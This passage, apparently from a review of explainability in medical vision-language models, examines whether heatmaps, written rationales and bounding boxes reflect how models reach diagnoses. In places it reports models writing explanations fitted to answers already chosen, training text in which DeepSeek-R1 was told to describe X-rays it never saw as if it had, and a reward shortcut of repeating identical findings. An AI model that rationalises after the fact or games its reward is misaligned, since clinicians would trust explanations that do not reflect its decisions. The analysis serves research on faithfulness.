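Even an unfaithful map could be useful if it looked odd whenever the answer was wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on two classifiers, using 303,768 decisions per model on data from the hospital that supplied the training data and from other hospitals in the United States and Vietnam. About half to two-thirds of the findings the classifiers reported were false. The researchers calculated each map's enrichment, which is the share of heat inside the chest divided by the share of the picture that the chest occupies. A value of 1 means the heat is no more concentrated on the chest than elsewhere.

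Enrichment predicted errors poorly. At the training hospital, it separated the DenseNet's correct findings from its false ones with an AUC of 0.484, no better than guessing, while the classifier's own confidence scored 0.646. Adding enrichment to confidence raised the AUC by no more than 0.011 at any hospital, and in Vietnam it made the DenseNet's error detection worse. Once confidence was taken into account, maps that concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Vietnam, so a rule learned at one hospital adjusted the error predictions in the wrong direction at the other.

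In Vietnam, 56.6% of the findings that the DenseNet reported were false. Keeping only the half with the highest enrichment lowered this to 50.3%, while keeping the half with the highest confidence lowered it to 42.1%. Any explanation sold as a safety check should filter out false findings at least as well as confidence does. Enrichment is a crude measure, since it only checks whether the heat is inside the chest, and a map centred on a chest drain would easily pass. A doctor looking at the map would notice more than that, and these figures don't show how clinicians respond to such maps.

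## Training models to write a rationale with the answer

A heatmap highlights a region of the image, but the doctor has to work out how the system interpreted it. A written rationale can give that interpretation, such as "the edge of the lung is visible, so there is air outside it". Current VLMs will write a rationale when asked, and some developers train models to write one with every answer. What a doctor can learn from the rationale depends on what that training rewarded and on whether the model writes it before or after the answer.

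### Rationales written from a known answer

A model can learn to write rationales by imitating examples, but the standard medical VQA datasets had questions and answers without rationales. In *MedThink*, Gai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) added rationales to VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA to create R-RAD, R-SLAKE and R-Path. To their knowledge, these were the first medical VQA benchmarks to include reasons for the answers.

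The data first needed cleaning because some reference answers contradicted each other. The answers for one chest X-ray described the image as normal but the right side of the diaphragm as abnormal. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, searched for such contradictions, and medical experts corrected the answers.

GPT-4V then received each image with its question and correct answer, and wrote a rationale. Experts accepted the rationale if it was coherent, relevant and medically accurate. Otherwise GPT-4V tried again, and after three failures an expert wrote the rationale. *MedThink* (Gai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the version of the paper published a year later, adds that the 12 annotators each had at least five years' experience. Three of them judged each rationale, and the majority decided whether to accept it.

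In one example from the later version, the question was whether the patient in a chest X-ray was female, and the reference answer was "yes". GPT-4V first refused to help, as it did for about 2% of the samples. It then replied that the X-ray did not directly show the patient's sex and that the answer might come from information elsewhere. The annotators rejected this reply because a reader could not infer the answer from it. They accepted the third reply, which described shadows consistent with breast tissue.

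The rejected reply may have been the most accurate account of what GPT-4V could get from the image. Requiring the answer to follow from the rationale removes such replies, so the remaining training text contains few examples of doubt. The accepted reply also justifies an answer that GPT-4V had already been given, so it does not record how GPT-4V would have decided or how the clinicians who wrote the original answers did.

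Developers still make training text this way. *CheXPO-v2* (2025) gave GPT-4o the question, the answer and the radiologist's report, and instructed it to find evidence in the image "to justify the given answer".

Other teams have recorded radiologists at work. Myronenko and colleagues built a web tool that captured experts' reasoning as they read chest X-rays, then used language models to rewrite about 100,000 hospital reports in the same style. *CheXthought* (2026) is a much larger collection, with 103,592 reasoning traces from 501 radiologists in 71 countries and a record of where they directed their attention. These traces come from radiologists' real decisions, but a model that learns to write like them may still reach its answers differently.

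### The training loss and the order of the output

The MedThink model is small, with 223 million parameters. Gai and colleagues trained it by minimising the usual loss for text:

$$L = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(Y_n \mid X, Y_1, \dots, Y_{n-1})$$

Here $X$ is the image and question, and $Y$ is the target text of $N$ tokens, containing both the answer and the rationale. Every token counts equally, so if the answer takes one token and the rationale takes 60, 60 of the 61 terms concern the rationale. None measures whether the rationale is faithful.

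The target text can put the answer $A$ or the rationale $R$ first. The probability of the pair can be split either way:

$$p(A, R \mid X) = p(A \mid X)\,p(R \mid X, A) = p(R \mid X)\,p(A \mid X, R)$$

The order in which a model writes the rationale and the answer affects its answers, because the model only approximates their probabilities and fixes each token before generating the next. A perfect model would assign the pair the same probability in either order. Gai and colleagues tried both orders, as well as a two-model sequence in which the first model writes a rationale and the second uses it, with the image and question, to answer. The table gives the accuracy on closed questions.

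| Output | R-RAD | R-SLAKE | R-Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only, no rationales in training | 79.0% | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Answer, then rationale | 83.5% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| Rationale, then answer | 73.9% | 80.8% | 83.1% |
| Two models in sequence | 80.5% | 79.1% | 87.2% |

R-RAD has only 272 closed test questions, so the gain from putting the answer first is 12 questions and the loss from putting the rationale first is 14. But putting the answer first helped, and putting the rationale first hurt, on all three datasets. The two-model sequence gained a little on two datasets and lost 3.4 points on the third.

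Better rationales did not improve the results of the rationale-first order. When Gai and colleagues trained on unchecked rationales from Gemini Pro, that order scored 79.4% on R-RAD, 5.5 points more than with expert-checked rationales from GPT-4V. They attribute this to the "instability" of the method, which doesn't explain much. A more likely reason is that the model is trained and used under different conditions. In training, it learns to predict the answer from an expert-checked rationale that implies the correct one, but in use it has to rely on its own rationale, which may be wrong. Checked rationales would make this worse, because the more reliably the training text implies the answer, the less the model needs to use the image again.

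### Why a later rationale cannot have influenced the answer

When the model writes the answer before the rationale $R$, the answer's probability is $p(A \mid X)$, which is not conditioned on $R$. The rationale can then affect which answer is returned only if the software generates several complete replies and keeps the one with the highest total probability.

In one of the errors Gai and colleagues discuss, the X-ray shows a mass in the lower left lung. The answer-first model replied "no" and then wrote that there was no evidence of any masses. They conclude that a faulty rationale misguides the model, but here the wrong answer came first and the rationale followed from it.

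Training on rationales could still have made the answers more accurate. To predict a phrase about abnormal white areas in the lung, a model needs image features that also help it answer whether the lung is healthy. After training, a developer could delete the rationale from every reply without changing any answers. The gain of 4.5 points on R-RAD is therefore evidence that training on rationales was useful, but not that the rationales are faithful.

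Gai and colleagues also tested whether the rationales could help another model. Gemini Pro's accuracy rose from 73.5% alone to 79.8% with the answer-first rationales on R-RAD, and from 69.0% to 78.1% on R-SLAKE. However, Gemini Pro may have taken MedThink's answers from them. MedThink had answered 83.5% of the R-RAD questions and 86.3% of the R-SLAKE questions correctly, and it was trained on texts from which a reader could infer the answer.

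### Rewarding the answer

Reinforcement learning avoids the need for example rationales. The model generates replies, a rule scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. *MedVLM-R1* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Qwen2-VL-2B, a general VLM with two billion parameters, using 600 multiple-choice questions about MRI scans. The instructions required the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer letter between another.

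A reply earned one point for using the markers correctly with no text outside them. It earned another point for giving only the correct letter, or half a point if it added an explanation to the letter or wrote out the option instead. The maximum was 2 points, and a reply in the wrong format scored 0 even if its answer was correct.

Their algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares replies to the same question with each other. The model writes $G$ replies, six in this case, and the advantage of reply $i$ is

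$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the six rewards vary. Suppose the X-ray of the patient with the chest drain comes with four options, of which A, pneumothorax, is correct. The model might write these six invented replies:

| Reasoning | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
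| Describes the lung edge | A | 2 | +0.89 |
| Mentions only the drain | A | 2 | +0.89 |
| "Let us look at the image" | A | 2 | +0.89 |
| Describes the lung edge | C | 1 | −0.45 |
| Describes healthy lungs | D | 1 | −0.45 |
| Describes the lung edge, without markers | A | 0 | −1.79 |

The mean reward is 1.33 and the standard deviation 0.75. Training then changes the model's parameters $\theta$ to increase

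$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of reply $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability before the update. Raising this ratio improves the objective when the advantage is positive, and lowering it does so when the advantage is negative. The clip function limits how much one update can gain from either change. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes drift from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

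The first three replies get the same advantage, although one describes the evidence, one mentions only the drain and one has no reasoning. The fourth reply describes the lung edge correctly, but training makes the whole reply less probable because its answer letter is wrong. The reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is true, whether it refers to the image or whether the answer depended on it. The drift penalty keeps the wording close to what the original model would have written, but that was a general model with no special medical training.

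Pan and colleagues found that some correct answers followed reasoning with no content, such as a statement that the model would analyse the image. Other replies contained reasoning that supported a different option from the one chosen. For one spine MRI, the model ruled out a stomach ulcer and liver cirrhosis because the image showed a spine, then chose correctly between the remaining two options without giving a reason. Pan and colleagues ask whether the model sometimes fits an explanation to an answer it has already predicted.

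The model trained with reinforcement learning to write its reasoning answered more accurately than the same base model trained in the ordinary way on the same 600 questions and answers. On 300 test questions for each type of image, it scored 95.3% on MRI, 70.3% on CT and 69.0% on X-rays, compared with 94.0%, 54.3% and 34.0% for the other model. Pan and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with the better results on unfamiliar images. However, the two models differed both in training method and in whether they wrote reasoning, so the comparison can't show what the reasoning contributed.

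Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Med-R1*, separated the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of writing a rationale. They used the same base model and algorithm to train one version to reason before answering and another to give only the letter. The second version got no reward for accuracy if it wrote anything outside the answer markers. They trained each version on one of eight image types at a time and tested it on all eight. The version without reasoning averaged 72.5%, compared with 69.9% for the version with it. On ultrasound images, the version with reasoning did better, scoring 57.3% compared with 54.4%. When they trained on one type of question at a time, the two versions were almost level, at 75.2% and 74.6%. Most of the benefit of reinforcement learning in these experiments therefore did not require a written rationale.

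The reasoning version's replies also became shorter during training. Lai and colleagues suggest that the reward discourages wordy or unfaithful reasoning, but a reward based only on the answer letter and the format cannot detect unfaithful reasoning. A simpler explanation is that longer reasoning did not earn more points.

Developers have since scaled up the method. CheXOne, described in *A Reasoning-Enabled Vision-Language Foundation Model for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), writes a reasoning trace with its predictions. Its developers trained it first on example instructions and then with reinforcement learning. *CARE-X* (2026) reports that CheXOne has three billion parameters, that its training data comprised 14.7 million samples covering 36 tasks, and that its developers used GRPO for answering questions, writing reports and locating findings.

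A reward can also cover the reasoning if there is something to check it against. *ChestX-Reasoner* (2025) uses reasoning sentences from hospital reports for this, though not every training sample has a report. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes rewarding both the reasoning and the finished report, which worked substantially better than rewarding either alone. When the reward did not check each location together with its finding, the model took the shortcut of writing identical findings for different regions. Rewarding the reasoning makes it more likely to be correct, but a model could still earn the full reward by describing the X-ray accurately and reaching its conclusion some other way.

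### A separate component for the explanation

Developers can also add separate software to explain a model's answers, leaving the model itself unchanged. Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2025) built such a system for pathology images in *MedXplain-VQA*. BLIP-2, a VLM that they fine-tuned on PathVQA, answers the question, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrites the question in more medical language. Grad-CAM produces a heatmap from the last layer of BLIP-2's image encoder. The software draws boxes around the hottest areas, keeps at most five and enlarges each by 12%. The system then produces a chain of thought in six fixed steps, from describing the image to a clinical conclusion. Finally, Gemini 1.5 Flash receives the image, heatmap, boxes, chain of thought and BLIP-2's answer, and writes the text that the user reads. The whole process takes 24 to 28 seconds.

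A developer can inspect or replace each part of a modular system. But BLIP-2 gives the first answer, and Gemini then receives that answer and writes an explanation to fit it, much as GPT-4V did for the MedThink datasets. Gemini's only evidence of how BLIP-2 reached its answer is the heatmap, which has all the weaknesses of Grad-CAM. If Gemini replaces BLIP-2's answer with a different one, the heatmap explains an answer that the user never sees.

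Nguyen and colleagues report a composite score of 0.683 for their best configuration and 0.378 for a basic one without heatmaps or a chain of thought. The score combines five measures:

$$0.25\,T + 0.25\,C + 0.20\,S + 0.15\,H + 0.15\,Q$$

$T$ measures the use of medical terms, $C$ coherence, $S$ clinical structure, $H$ the quality of the heatmap and $Q$ the system's confidence in its own reasoning. The basic system gets zero for $H$ and $Q$ because it has no heatmap or chain of thought. The best system gets 0.959 for $H$ and 0.890 for $Q$, which together add 0.277 to its total, or about 91% of its improvement over the basic system. The remaining 0.028 comes from the text measures, $T$, $C$ and $S$.

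The five measures don't include the accuracy of the answer, so a fluent explanation of a wrong diagnosis could score well. Each configuration also answered a different set of 100 questions. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that no physician assessed the explanations and call this a critical gap. The score is evidence that the system produces all the parts of an explanation that its designers wanted, but it provides very little evidence about whether a doctor could rely on them.

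### Whether reasoning first makes answers less accurate

A rationale can influence the answer only if the model writes it first. MedThink and Med-R1 suggest that this can make the answers worse, but both used small models trained for the purpose. In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared direct answering with chain of thought in seven existing models. They changed only the instruction, asking for a single word or phrase in one condition and for step-by-step reasoning followed by the answer in the other. The table gives the average accuracy over the PathVQA, SLAKE, VQA-RAD, PMC-VQA and OmniMedVQA benchmarks.

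| Model | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.4% | 59.1% | −3.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 63.2% | 58.2% | −5.0 |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 70.4% | 61.9% | −8.5 |
| Hulu-Med-7B (medical) | 76.4% | 62.1% | −14.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.1% | 67.0% | −5.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.5% | 46.2% | −4.3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 58.4% | 57.0% | −1.4 |

Chain of thought lowered every model's average score, by about six points overall. It raised the score in only one of the 35 model-benchmark pairs, by 0.08 points. The same change of instruction made Qwen3-VL more accurate on five non-medical benchmarks. All seven models are small or economical, and companies have since released stronger ones, for which the size of the effect may differ.

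Some of the loss may come from the form of the answers. Reference answers in these datasets are short, so a model's answers match them more easily when it is told to use a single word or phrase. Hulu-Med lost 24 points on SLAKE and 23 on PathVQA, both of which contain open questions, but only 5 on OmniMedVQA, where the model picks from a list. But the form of the answers can't explain all of the loss, because Lingshu lost almost 19 points on OmniMedVQA.

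Wu and colleagues blame perception. In their account, a model that reasons first turns the image into a description, and then relies increasingly on that description as the text grows longer. A mistake in the first sentence therefore affects everything after it. The chance of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(D)\,P(\text{correct} \mid D) + \big(1 - P(D)\big)\,P(\text{correct} \mid \text{not } D)$$

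where $D$ means that the description is right. Suppose the model describes the lung edge correctly 70% of the time, and then answers correctly in 95% of cases after a right description and 20% after a wrong one. Its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 72.5%. A model that answered directly with 75% accuracy would do better, even though it reasons less well from a correct description.

To test this account, they gave Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 increasingly blurred images from OmniMedVQA. Chain-of-thought accuracy dropped sharply as the blur increased, while direct-answering accuracy declined more slowly. Removing the image or replacing it with a black one also lowered accuracy more with chain of thought than with direct answering.

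These results are consistent with the idea that chain of thought depends more on the image than direct answering does. They also make direct answering's accuracy less impressive, because a model that keeps much of its accuracy without an image must be getting those answers from the wording, which Wu and colleagues call "pseudo-robustness". The same language prior may explain part of direct answering's lead on ordinary images. If so, a system could make more use of the X-ray with chain of thought even if it lowers accuracy by a few points. The image swaps that Lotfinia and colleagues used would be a good way to check this, since they measure whether answers change with the patient's condition.

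The results of the test with no image have another possible explanation. A model that writes several sentences can state that the image is missing and decline to answer. Accuracy scoring counts this as an error, although a doctor would prefer it to a confident guess.

### Supplying the missing perception

If poor perception is the cause, chain-of-thought performance should recover when the prompt supplies visual information. Wu and colleagues tested this on SLAKE, the only one of their benchmarks with boxes around relevant regions. They added to the prompt the box coordinates, a description of the image from what they call an expert-level model, or both.

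| Model | Direct, no help | Direct, description | Direct, both | Chain of thought, no help | Chain of thought, description | Chain of thought, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.9% | 82.0% | 84.4% | 66.2% | 81.2% | 84.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 74.0% | 82.0% | 85.1% | 68.7% | 80.0% | 85.3% |
| Lingshu-7B | 82.0% | 82.4% | 85.6% | 75.8% | 78.5% | 85.8% |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.4% | 87.6% | 88.5% | 63.2% | 71.8% | 77.9% |

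The combined help improved chain of thought more than direct answering in all four models. In three of them, chain of thought caught up and finished 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points ahead, a lead too small to count as an advantage. In the fourth, Hulu-Med, it remained more than ten points behind direct answering.

The descriptions could have given away the answers. For example, a description that mentions a mass in the left lung reveals whether there is a mass, which organ is abnormal and which side it is on. A model that reads the answer in the description has not recovered its ability to reason about the image. The risk is greater if the describing model received the question or the reference answer, as GPT-4V did for MedThink. Wu and colleagues do not say what their describing model received, and they report no check for leaked answers.

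Their figures are consistent with such a leak. Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 started two points apart, but both reached exactly 82.00% when they answered directly with descriptions. This may be because both relied mostly on the same text, though it could be a coincidence. Chain-of-thought accuracy fell severely when the boxes and descriptions were wrong, so the model followed them even when they did not match the image. The boxes may also leak information, because a box labelled as a lesion reveals that there is a lesion and where it is.

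A text-only control would settle much of this. If a language model given the question and the description, but no image, scored about 80%, the descriptions would contain most of the answers. Writing the descriptions without knowledge of the question would also make the test fairer. Until someone runs these checks, the SLAKE results support only a weak version of the perception hypothesis, that models answer better when the prompt contains accurate information about the image. Direct answering also improved with this information, by 12.4 points in Qwen3-VL.

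Wu and colleagues suggest that hospitals could take such guidance from existing reports and referral notes. But in the *ModaLens* experiments, a medical model given the radiologist's report changed its answer far less often when the X-ray changed. A hospital that followed the suggestion might get answers that were more accurate but depended less on the image.

### Results in favour of reasoning

Some papers from 2026, however, report benefits from this kind of training. *Step-CoT* (Fan, Ou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset of more than 10,000 cases and 70,000 question–answer pairs, with expert-curated reasoning steps that follow the order of a clinical diagnosis. It reports that training on this dataset improved both accuracy and interpretability. *CheXthought* reports that models trained on its radiologists' traces classified diseases more accurately and expressed uncertainty better.

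These findings are compatible with those of Wu and colleagues, who changed only the instruction, without training a model. A model that has learned from expert reasoning may describe an X-ray well enough for the description to help it answer. The version of Med-R1 that reasoned first had no such examples, and Lai and colleagues attribute its lower accuracy to reasoning habits learned from general text. But the quality of the examples cannot be the only factor, because the rationale-first version of MedThink learned from expert-checked text and still lost accuracy.

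A gain from training on expert reasoning also does not prove that reasoning before the answer helped. MedThink improved most consistently when the rationale came after the answer and so could not have affected it. Isolating the effect of reasoning first would require training one model on the expert steps, then comparing its answers when it writes the steps before the answer, after it, and not at all.

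*Think Before You Locate* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison, for a task in which the model has to mark a structure in a series of medical images. The researchers trained one version of Qwen3.5-4B on the locations alone and another on reasoning as well, for the same number of steps, and tested both on the same 9,630 items. The benefit of reasoning varied strongly by task and was largest where the model had to work out a relation between several images before it could locate anything. Removing the reasoning from the context lowered scores by 9.5 points on tracking an object from image to image and by 4.3 on matching different views. Substituting reasoning that did not match the task lowered them much more, which suggests that the model was using the content of the text, even though the training rationales had again come from a writer who knew the answer.

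Most questions in medical VQA benchmarks, such as whether a finding is present, concern a single image and take only one or two steps to answer. Writing a rationale for these questions adds little useful reasoning and gives the model several chances to describe the image wrongly. Rationales would be more likely to help with questions that require a comparison, such as whether a pneumothorax has grown since the previous day's X-ray.

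## Linking each reasoning step to a marked region of the image

A doctor who reads "the edge of the lung is visible on the right" still has to find that edge. Some developers therefore train models to give a location with each claim. The location may be a box, given by its corner coordinates, or a mask, which marks individual pixels. The doctor can then check the claim against that part of the image. If the model described a mass but drew the box around healthy lung, the claim would be easy to reject.

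### A box is part of the output

Many models learn from example boxes to write a box as text, producing its four numbers token by token. Unlike a heatmap, which separate software produces to try to measure what influenced the answer, the box is part of the model's learned output. A model can place a box correctly because it has learned where radiologists draw them, even if its answer was not based on that region.

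The usual score for a box is intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the combined area, which Xiong and colleagues also used to score heatmaps. For a model's box $P$ and an expert's box $E$, it is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap E|}{|P \cup E|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical ones. Suppose a radiologist marks a lung edge with a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the model's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far right. The boxes share 2,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.33. If both boxes were 100 by 200 pixels, roughly the shape of a whole lung, the same error would give 16,000 / 24,000 = 0.67. The same position error therefore lowers IoU much more for small targets.

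### S-Chain

Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *S-Chain*, a dataset in which doctors drew the boxes and wrote the reasoning. It contains 12,325 brain MRI slices from 64 people, taken from a public collection for research on Alzheimer's disease. Three doctors from different institutions chose the slices, marked regions that the disease tends to affect, described what they saw and graded it. The team kept only annotations on which at least two doctors agreed, so the 100% agreement it reports follows from that rule. Linguists corrected machine translations into 15 other languages, bringing the total to 788,800 question–answer pairs.

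The model receives a slice and a question about the patient's dementia status. It replies in four stages, giving the coordinates of the relevant region, a description, a grade on a standard scale, and a diagnosis of no dementia, mild dementia or moderate dementia. In one slice, the experts noted only a mildly widened choroid fissure, a narrow cleft beside the hippocampus, with no widening of the nearby fluid space and no shrinkage. This scores 1 on the Scheltens scale, which runs from 0 to 4. A grade of 1 points towards no dementia, since the annotation guidelines quote cutoffs of 2 and 2.5 for people aged 75. GPT-4.1 described the same slice as showing a mass pressing on the left frontal region.

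If $B$ is the box, $D$ the description, $G$ the grade and $A$ the diagnosis, the probability of the whole reply to question $Q$ about image $I$ is

$$P(B \mid I,Q)\;P(D \mid I,Q,B)\;P(G \mid I,Q,B,D)\;P(A \mid I,Q,B,D,G)$$

As in any chain of thought, later stages can depend on the earlier ones but need not, because $I$ appears in every factor.

Le-Duc and colleagues trained five models on the diagnosis alone and then on all four stages. The table gives the accuracy of the diagnosis.

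| Model | Diagnosis only | All four stages | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExGra-Med (medical) | 49.4% | 60.4% | +11.0 |
| LLaVA-Med (medical) | 46.8% | 55.7% | +8.9 |
| MedGemma (medical) | 45.9% | 59.4% | +13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 50.5% | 55.0% | +4.5 |
| InternVL2.5 | 50.5% | 53.4% | +2.9 |

All five improved, but the 1,542 test slices come from only nine patients, so one unusual brain could move a score by several points. Answering "no dementia" every time would score 36.4%. The comparison for Qwen2.5-VL is uneven because the team trained the four-stage version for twice as many passes through the data and at a higher learning rate.

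The scores for the separate stages show that the models drew poor boxes. Mean IoU was 0.253 for ExGra-Med and 0.233 for LLaVA-Med, both lower than the IoU of the half-misplaced box in the example above. When Le-Duc and colleagues trained the same models on boxes and reasoning from GPT-4.1, which had been given the correct diagnosis in advance, mean IoU fell to about 0.04. Yet they report that training on expert annotations instead of GPT-4.1's raised accuracy by only four to five points. GPT-4.1's descriptions were also worse, so the near-total loss of correct boxes can explain only part of that small difference.

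### Whether the text follows the region

To find out how the stages depend on each other, Le-Duc and colleagues gave ExGra-Med the experts' work for some stages and had it generate the rest. Diagnostic accuracy rose by about two points, to 62%, when they supplied the correct boxes, and to 99% when they also supplied the correct descriptions.

The diagnosis clearly depended on the description, which depended little on the box. The researchers observed that the model often named the right anatomy but made little use of the coordinates. When they instead highlighted the region on the image, accuracy reached 73%. Writing coordinates as text may be a bad way to direct a model to a region. An expert's box can also reveal part of the answer, as the region hints in Wu and colleagues' prompts might have done.

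The 99% figure is weaker evidence about the model's reasoning than it seems. Slices from the same patient can have different diagnoses in S-Chain, which suggests that the label partly reflects the shrinkage visible in each slice. If so, an expert's description of the shrinkage almost determines the label, and a model could predict the label from that description without the image.

In another experiment, they changed the boxes during training. ExGra-Med scored 60.4% with the correct boxes, 55.4% with boxes taken from other slices, and 44.4% with no boxes. They conclude that accurate boxes are critical, but boxes from the wrong slice recovered 11 of the 16 points lost by removing boxes. Those boxes may still roughly mark the relevant structures, since brains are alike, or the extra training stage may have helped for some other reason. The version without boxes did worse than the one trained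 on the diagnosis alone.

Le-Duc and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that ties the description to the region:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \max\!\left(0,\; m + \frac{1}{|\bar{R}|}\sum_{j \in \bar{R}} \cos(c, v_j) - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} \cos(c, v_i)\right)$$

$c$ is the average of the model's internal vectors for the words of the description, $v_i$ is the vector for image patch $i$, $R$ is the set of patches inside the expert's region, and $\bar{R}$ is the set outside it. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The loss is zero when the description's average similarity to the patches inside the region exceeds its average similarity to those outside by at least the margin $m$. With a margin of 0.2, an average similarity of 0.5 inside and 0.4 outside gives a loss of 0.1, and raising the inside similarity to 0.6 reduces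 the loss to 0.

Accuracy rose from 60.4% to 62.5%, an increase of about 32 correct slices. The gain may not come from the link to the region, because the researchers added a second term at the same time that pushes apart the descriptions of different diagnoses. They do not report whether the descriptions followed the regions more closely.

*CoTBox-TTT* (2025) ties the region to the answer instead. For each new question, the software finds a box, answers once from the whole image and once from the part inside the box, and adjusts the model's prompts with a loss that links the two answers. Even if the answers agreed, that would not show which object they were based on, since a box around one side of the chest could contain both the lung edge and the drain.

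### Boxes and masks on other images

Datasets with boxes are much larger for chest X-rays, because software can make the boxes from existing material. *GEMeX* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2024) contains 1.6 million questions about 151,025 chest X-rays and gives each question an answer, a reason and a location. One language model matched each sentence in the X-ray reports to one of 30 anatomical regions, and another, GPT-4o, wrote the questions from these reports. Software then replaced each region's name with its coordinates. Radiologists checked 3,291 test questions and corrected about ten answers and three locations.

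A GEMeX box marks an anatomical region, such as the left lower lung, rather than the disease in it. A version of LLaVA-Med trained on GEMeX had a mean IoU between 0.48 and 0.55, depending on question type, compared with 0.18 to 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini.

A follow-up, *GEMeX-ThinkVG* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), moved the boxes into the reasoning. In one example, the question is what the lungs mainly show, and the correct option is "clear". The reasoning gives a box around both lungs, rules out consolidation, fluid and pneumothorax in turn by naming the sign of each, and ends with the answer. A doctor can follow it step by step. But DeepSeek-R1, a language model that cannot process images, wrote these texts. It was given the report and the correct answer, and told to write as if it were looking at the X-ray and never to mention the report. Three other language models had to approve each text,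 and a radiologist found no clinical inconsistencies in a sample of 800. The texts may well be medically sound, but a model trained on them learns to claim observations that DeepSeek-R1 never made.

The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning, giving it one point for a correct answer and one for correct locations. The location point requires the right number of boxes and a mean IoU above 0.75. Neither point depends on whether the model used the boxed regions to reach its answer.

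*MEDIC-AD* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses maps instead of boxes. Its model, built on Lingshu, compresses signs of abnormality into a few vectors, which the language model receives along with the ordinary image features. A separate decoder, trained on experts' pixel masks, draws the map by combining these vectors with image features. *MedSIGHT* (2026) also produces masks and derives its boxes from them.

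MEDIC-AD's maps had a mean IoU of 0.80 on chest X-rays, 0.84 on abdominal CT, 0.88 on brain tumours and 0.97 on retinal scans. Citrus-V, another medical VLM that outputs masks, scored between 0.02 and 0.33. However, Park and colleagues trained MEDIC-AD's decoder on parts of the same collections the test images came from, which probably explains much of the gap.

The map is better described as a good outline of the lesion than as visual evidence for the model's answer, as the paper calls it, because the decoder learned to match experts' masks and the language model can answer from the ordinary image features alone. In one of the paper's comparisons, a version of the model without the special vectors correctly answered 63.5% of questions about changes between two chest X-rays, compared with 65.5% with them, so the information behind the map made little difference to those answers.

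### Correct boxes that the answer did not need

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that correct boxes and correct answers do not always go together, in *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same medical questions and answers in three ways: with nothing added, with added examples whose boxes they had shuffled, and with added examples whose boxes were correct. The table gives the results on SLAKE.

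| Training | Mean IoU | Closed questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | no boxes | 77.1% | 80.0% |
| Answers and shuffled boxes | 0.02 | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Answers and correct boxes | 0.39 | 78.4% | 83.0% |

After training on answers alone, the model wrote no usable box for any of 418 requests and replied with phrases such as "Left Lung". After training with shuffled boxes, it wrote boxes, but they did not locate anything. Training with correct boxes enabled it to locate organs in images it had never seen, with a mean IoU of 0.36. Accuracy on closed questions hardly changed, and was highest after training with shuffled boxes.

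Chen and colleagues see this as an advantage, since developers can add boxes without losing accuracy. But it also means that a correct box is weak evidence about the source of the answer. An incorrect box is weak evidence too. The GEMeX team took GPT-4o-mini's poor boxes as a sign that it used shortcuts to answer, but it may only have had too little training in writing coordinates.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the model gave boxes and answers in response to separate requests. A box inside the reasoning could have more influence on the answer, which can be tested by changing the box and seeing whether the answer changes. But if the coordinates are changed after the model has written that object A is left of object B, the model can still answer from that unchanged sentence. *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?* (2026) avoids this problem by randomising the coordinates while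 the model is still writing. On everyday images, open models generally made no significant use of their boxes, except in counting tasks. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) describes a similar test for models that zoom in on part of an image. The test replaces the chosen part with one that barely overlaps it.

Medical models also need to be tested with wrong boxes while they are answering. Le-Duc and colleagues supplied correct boxes at that stage and used wrong ones only in training. For the patient with the drain, a tester could replace the coordinates of the lung edge with those of an empty corner of the image as the model writes them. If the model still described a lung edge and answered "yes", the box would not have influenced the description or the answer.

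Chen and colleagues tested a stronger use of boxes by showing models only the area inside them. They cropped SLAKE images to the correct box for 589 questions about anatomy and abnormalities. Accuracy on closed questions fell from 84.8% to 66.8% for GPT-5.5, from 78.3% to 66.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, and by 0.9 points for GPT-5.1. The researchers suspect that cropping removes context, such as which side of the body an organ is on. They acknowledge that the odd shape and size of the cropped images could also be to blame, and that random crops of equal size would help separate the two effects.

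### Findings without a natural box, and the cost of drawing one

A bounding box suits a single compact lesion, but one of the scales in S-Chain grades shrinkage of the whole cortex, and a box around the cortex would cover most of the brain. When a finding is absent, a dataset can only mark the area to search, as GEMeX does with its box around both lungs, and the doctor still has to search that area.

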